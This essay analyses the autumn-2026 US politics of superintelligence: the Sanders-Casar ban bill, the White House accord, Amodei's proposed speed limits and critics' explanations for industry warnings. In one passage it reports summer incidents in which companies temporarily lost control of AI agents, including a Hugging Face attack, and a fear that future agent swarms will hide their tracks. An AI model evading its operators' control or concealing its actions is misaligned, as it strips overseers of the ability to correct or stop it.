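On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then need federal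 approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

Several current employees of AI companies supported the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, said that on the current path the most likely outcome was an existential catastrophe. But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders was also thinking about the November midterm elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

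The bill and Amodei's plan address different dangers. Amodei wants to control how quickly AI becomes superhuman, because he thinks people can make it safe if they have time. Someone who fears superintelligence at any speed would gain little from this alone. Sanders and Casar want to ban superhuman AI permanently, which someone who fears only the speed would find excessive.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the accord left open the possibility of Congress later turning the commitments into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating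 ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

Trump also told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Sanders and Casar had used the word for something they wanted to outlaw. Because the administration now uses it for all AI, pollsters who ask Americans about superintelligence may find it harder to tell what people have in mind.

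The accord did produce deadlines. In early December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, after the companies have chosen their auditors.

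In his November essay, Amodei praised the accord but asked for a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would pace frontier AI more generally. He still opposed stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

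To enforce a speed limit, a regulator would have to measure how fast AI is progressing. OpenAI's progress has sped up as measured by pretraining loss, but not on broad tests of capability. A company near the limit would have a strong incentive to argue for whichever measure made its progress look slowest.

### Sincere, but perhaps mistaken

People disagreed in September about why the industry was raising the alarm. The simplest explanation is that its researchers were frightened and said so. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and Scholz supported a bill that could end much of his employer's work. AI researchers had also been sharing high estimates of the risk of catastrophe for years before there was a share sale to promote.

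People who sincerely fear advanced AI can still be wrong about it. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the writer Andrew Sharp suggests treating people in frontier AI as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He points out that in 2019 OpenAI's researchers, including Amodei, thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. He also notes that Amodei warned in 2025 of unemployment reaching 20%.

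The GPT-2 example supports Sharp, since OpenAI released the full model nine months later without disaster. Amodei's warning about unemployment doesn't yet, because he gave it one to five years to come true. Sharp also questions how AI would kill everyone. He notes that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that banks keep backups disconnected from any network.

Someone can expect AI to improve itself without being afraid of it. Sharp, for example, is sure that some version of recursive self-improvement will exist soon, if it doesn't already. But he doubts that the resulting agents will have malicious aims of their own, and he thinks people could probably stop them if they did.

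David Futrelle replied to such sceptics in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, arguing that the summer's incidents had settled the question. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) compares the incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. It quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who felt that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover and feared that future swarms would hide their tracks better. The incidents are good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence about extinction, since people noticed, the damage was small, and nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a takeover has occurred.

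### Marketing before a share sale

Other critics treated the warnings as advertising, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Thompson, who takes the danger seriously, also noticed that companies often sound like they are bragging when they announce their accelerating progress.

This explanation fits some of the statements better than others. A company that wants to impress investors might well publish figures on how much code its AI writes, but it is less likely to want its head of alignment science to announce that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Axios reports that people widely described Hubinger's post either as fear marketing or as a nightmare for Anthropic's communications staff, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

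Coxon, who had accused his own employer of acting irresponsibly, said that his warning wasn't a "marketing stunt". OpenAI, meanwhile, postponed its share sale. Someone who was only trying to raise the share price would have had little reason to do that, although a company can have several reasons for such a delay, and safety is the most flattering one to give.

Sacks suggested another financial motive. He said companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so they weren't slowing down purely out of altruism. He may be right, but a company has that motive only if the danger is real and its product could help someone carry out such an attack.

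### A bid to write the rules

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks people should not follow his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already has. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay his company's share sale.

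Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply to the company they were supposed to check. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before it collapsed.

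METR's work at Anthropic that autumn was an early test of this arrangement, with mixed results. METR publicly questioned the company's claim that it hadn't crossed a safety threshold, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and the public had no way to overrule it. Karpf is therefore probably right that evaluators need legal powers. Amodei had called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and by November he wanted embedded evaluators written into law.

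Sacks made a similar accusation from the other political side. He wrote that if companies didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Although they share this suspicion, Karpf wants the government to regulate the companies more strictly, and Sacks wants it to leave them alone.

A rule that helps Anthropic may also protect the public. Hygiene inspections that close dirty restaurants, for example, benefit both careful restaurants and their customers. Anthropic's position on rules that would hurt it more than its rivals would help show whether it is using safety to gain an advantage. A strict limit on the speed of AI development might be one such rule, because the leading company has the most progress to give up.

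### A panic that hides nearer harms

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), the technology journalist Karl Bode calls claims of mass extinction by software completely unsubstantiated and says the people making them lack experience or credentials. He thinks the press used these claims to attract clicks and ignored a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function. He also mentions more immediate harms, including insurers using automated systems to deny people health care and employers using AI against organised labour.

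Bode is right that the claim of extinction rests on argument, not observation. But much of his article attacks a claim that Coxon and Hubinger didn't make. He describes Hubinger as estimating the chance that software "goes sentient" and kills everyone, but Hubinger warned about superintelligence and self-improvement. A system can break into a computer without being conscious, just as a chess program can win without wanting anything.

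He also accepts more of the danger than his title suggests. He thinks that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that the fear of faster automated hacking is largely genuine.

The experiments on headlines found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. But Bode's complaint is mainly about newspapers and regulators, which those experiments didn't study. Some politicians combined the two kinds of danger that September. Barack Obama, for instance, advised Democrats to campaign on AI safety, child protection and job losses together. His advice is an example of fear about the future helping to put present problems on the agenda, though it doesn't show how much space newspapers gave to each.

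The accord could support Bode's case. If regulators no longer work, voluntary promises are a poor substitute for them. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a similar argument for the bill, that the country can't let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

### A Cold War tactic

A proposal to slow down can look to Beijing like a way for the leading country to keep its lead. Amodei says openly that he wants companies to pace themselves without sacrificing America's lead, and that he wants the US to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. He also drew a comparison to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles on each side while leaving both able to deter an attack.

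Simple arithmetic supports the suspicion. If China is four months behind and a treaty makes both countries go half as fast, the gap in progress stays the same, but China needs eight months to cover it, which gives the leader more time in front.

But China could lose far more without a limit, because an intelligence explosion in the United States would greatly widen the gap. If China expects to lose the race, it has good reason to want everyone to slow down. The missile treaties worked between governments that distrusted each other, although inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure progress inside a data centre.

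The two governments took a small step that September, when Xi Jinping visited the United States. Amodei writes that the White House acted to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent an accident from leading to war, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

### What moved politicians

Fear of an intelligence explosion had begun to enter politics before Coxon resigned. More than a thousand employees had signed their statement in July, Sanders had been pushing for a ban since at least 3 September, and Pachocki's essay appeared two days before the resignation. Amodei gave faster progress and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons for changing his mind, and did not list Coxon among them.

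Americans had already turned against AI over concerns unrelated to extinction, such as jobs, electricity bills and data centres. People in both parties complained about the loss of farmland and water, and candidates from both avoided any association with data centres. The companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown 51 days before the midterms, and Berkowitz thought legislators had suddenly realised they could win votes by being tough on AI.

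Coxon's posts still seem to have made a difference. Calls for new rules multiplied within days, and Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". But Fortune notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lost prominent employees over safety before, without a similar effect. This suggests that the warning alone was not enough. The most likely explanation is that Coxon resigned just after the security incidents, when voters were already annoyed with the industry and an election was close, though the polls can't separate these causes.

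The fear of losing to China worked against a slowdown, and it influenced the government more than the fear of an intelligence explosion did. In mid-September, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation looked unlikely before a major incident. Two weeks later, the companies got a voluntary accord and the president's backing for more data centres. By early December, Congress had passed neither the speed limits that Amodei wanted nor the ban that Sanders and Casar wanted.

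Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can reasonably want to develop AI faster if they expect the explosion to give the leading country a decisive advantage and they trust their own side. Trump said that the dangers wouldn't happen and that whoever wins AI wins, and the second belief alone was enough reason for him to reject a slowdown.
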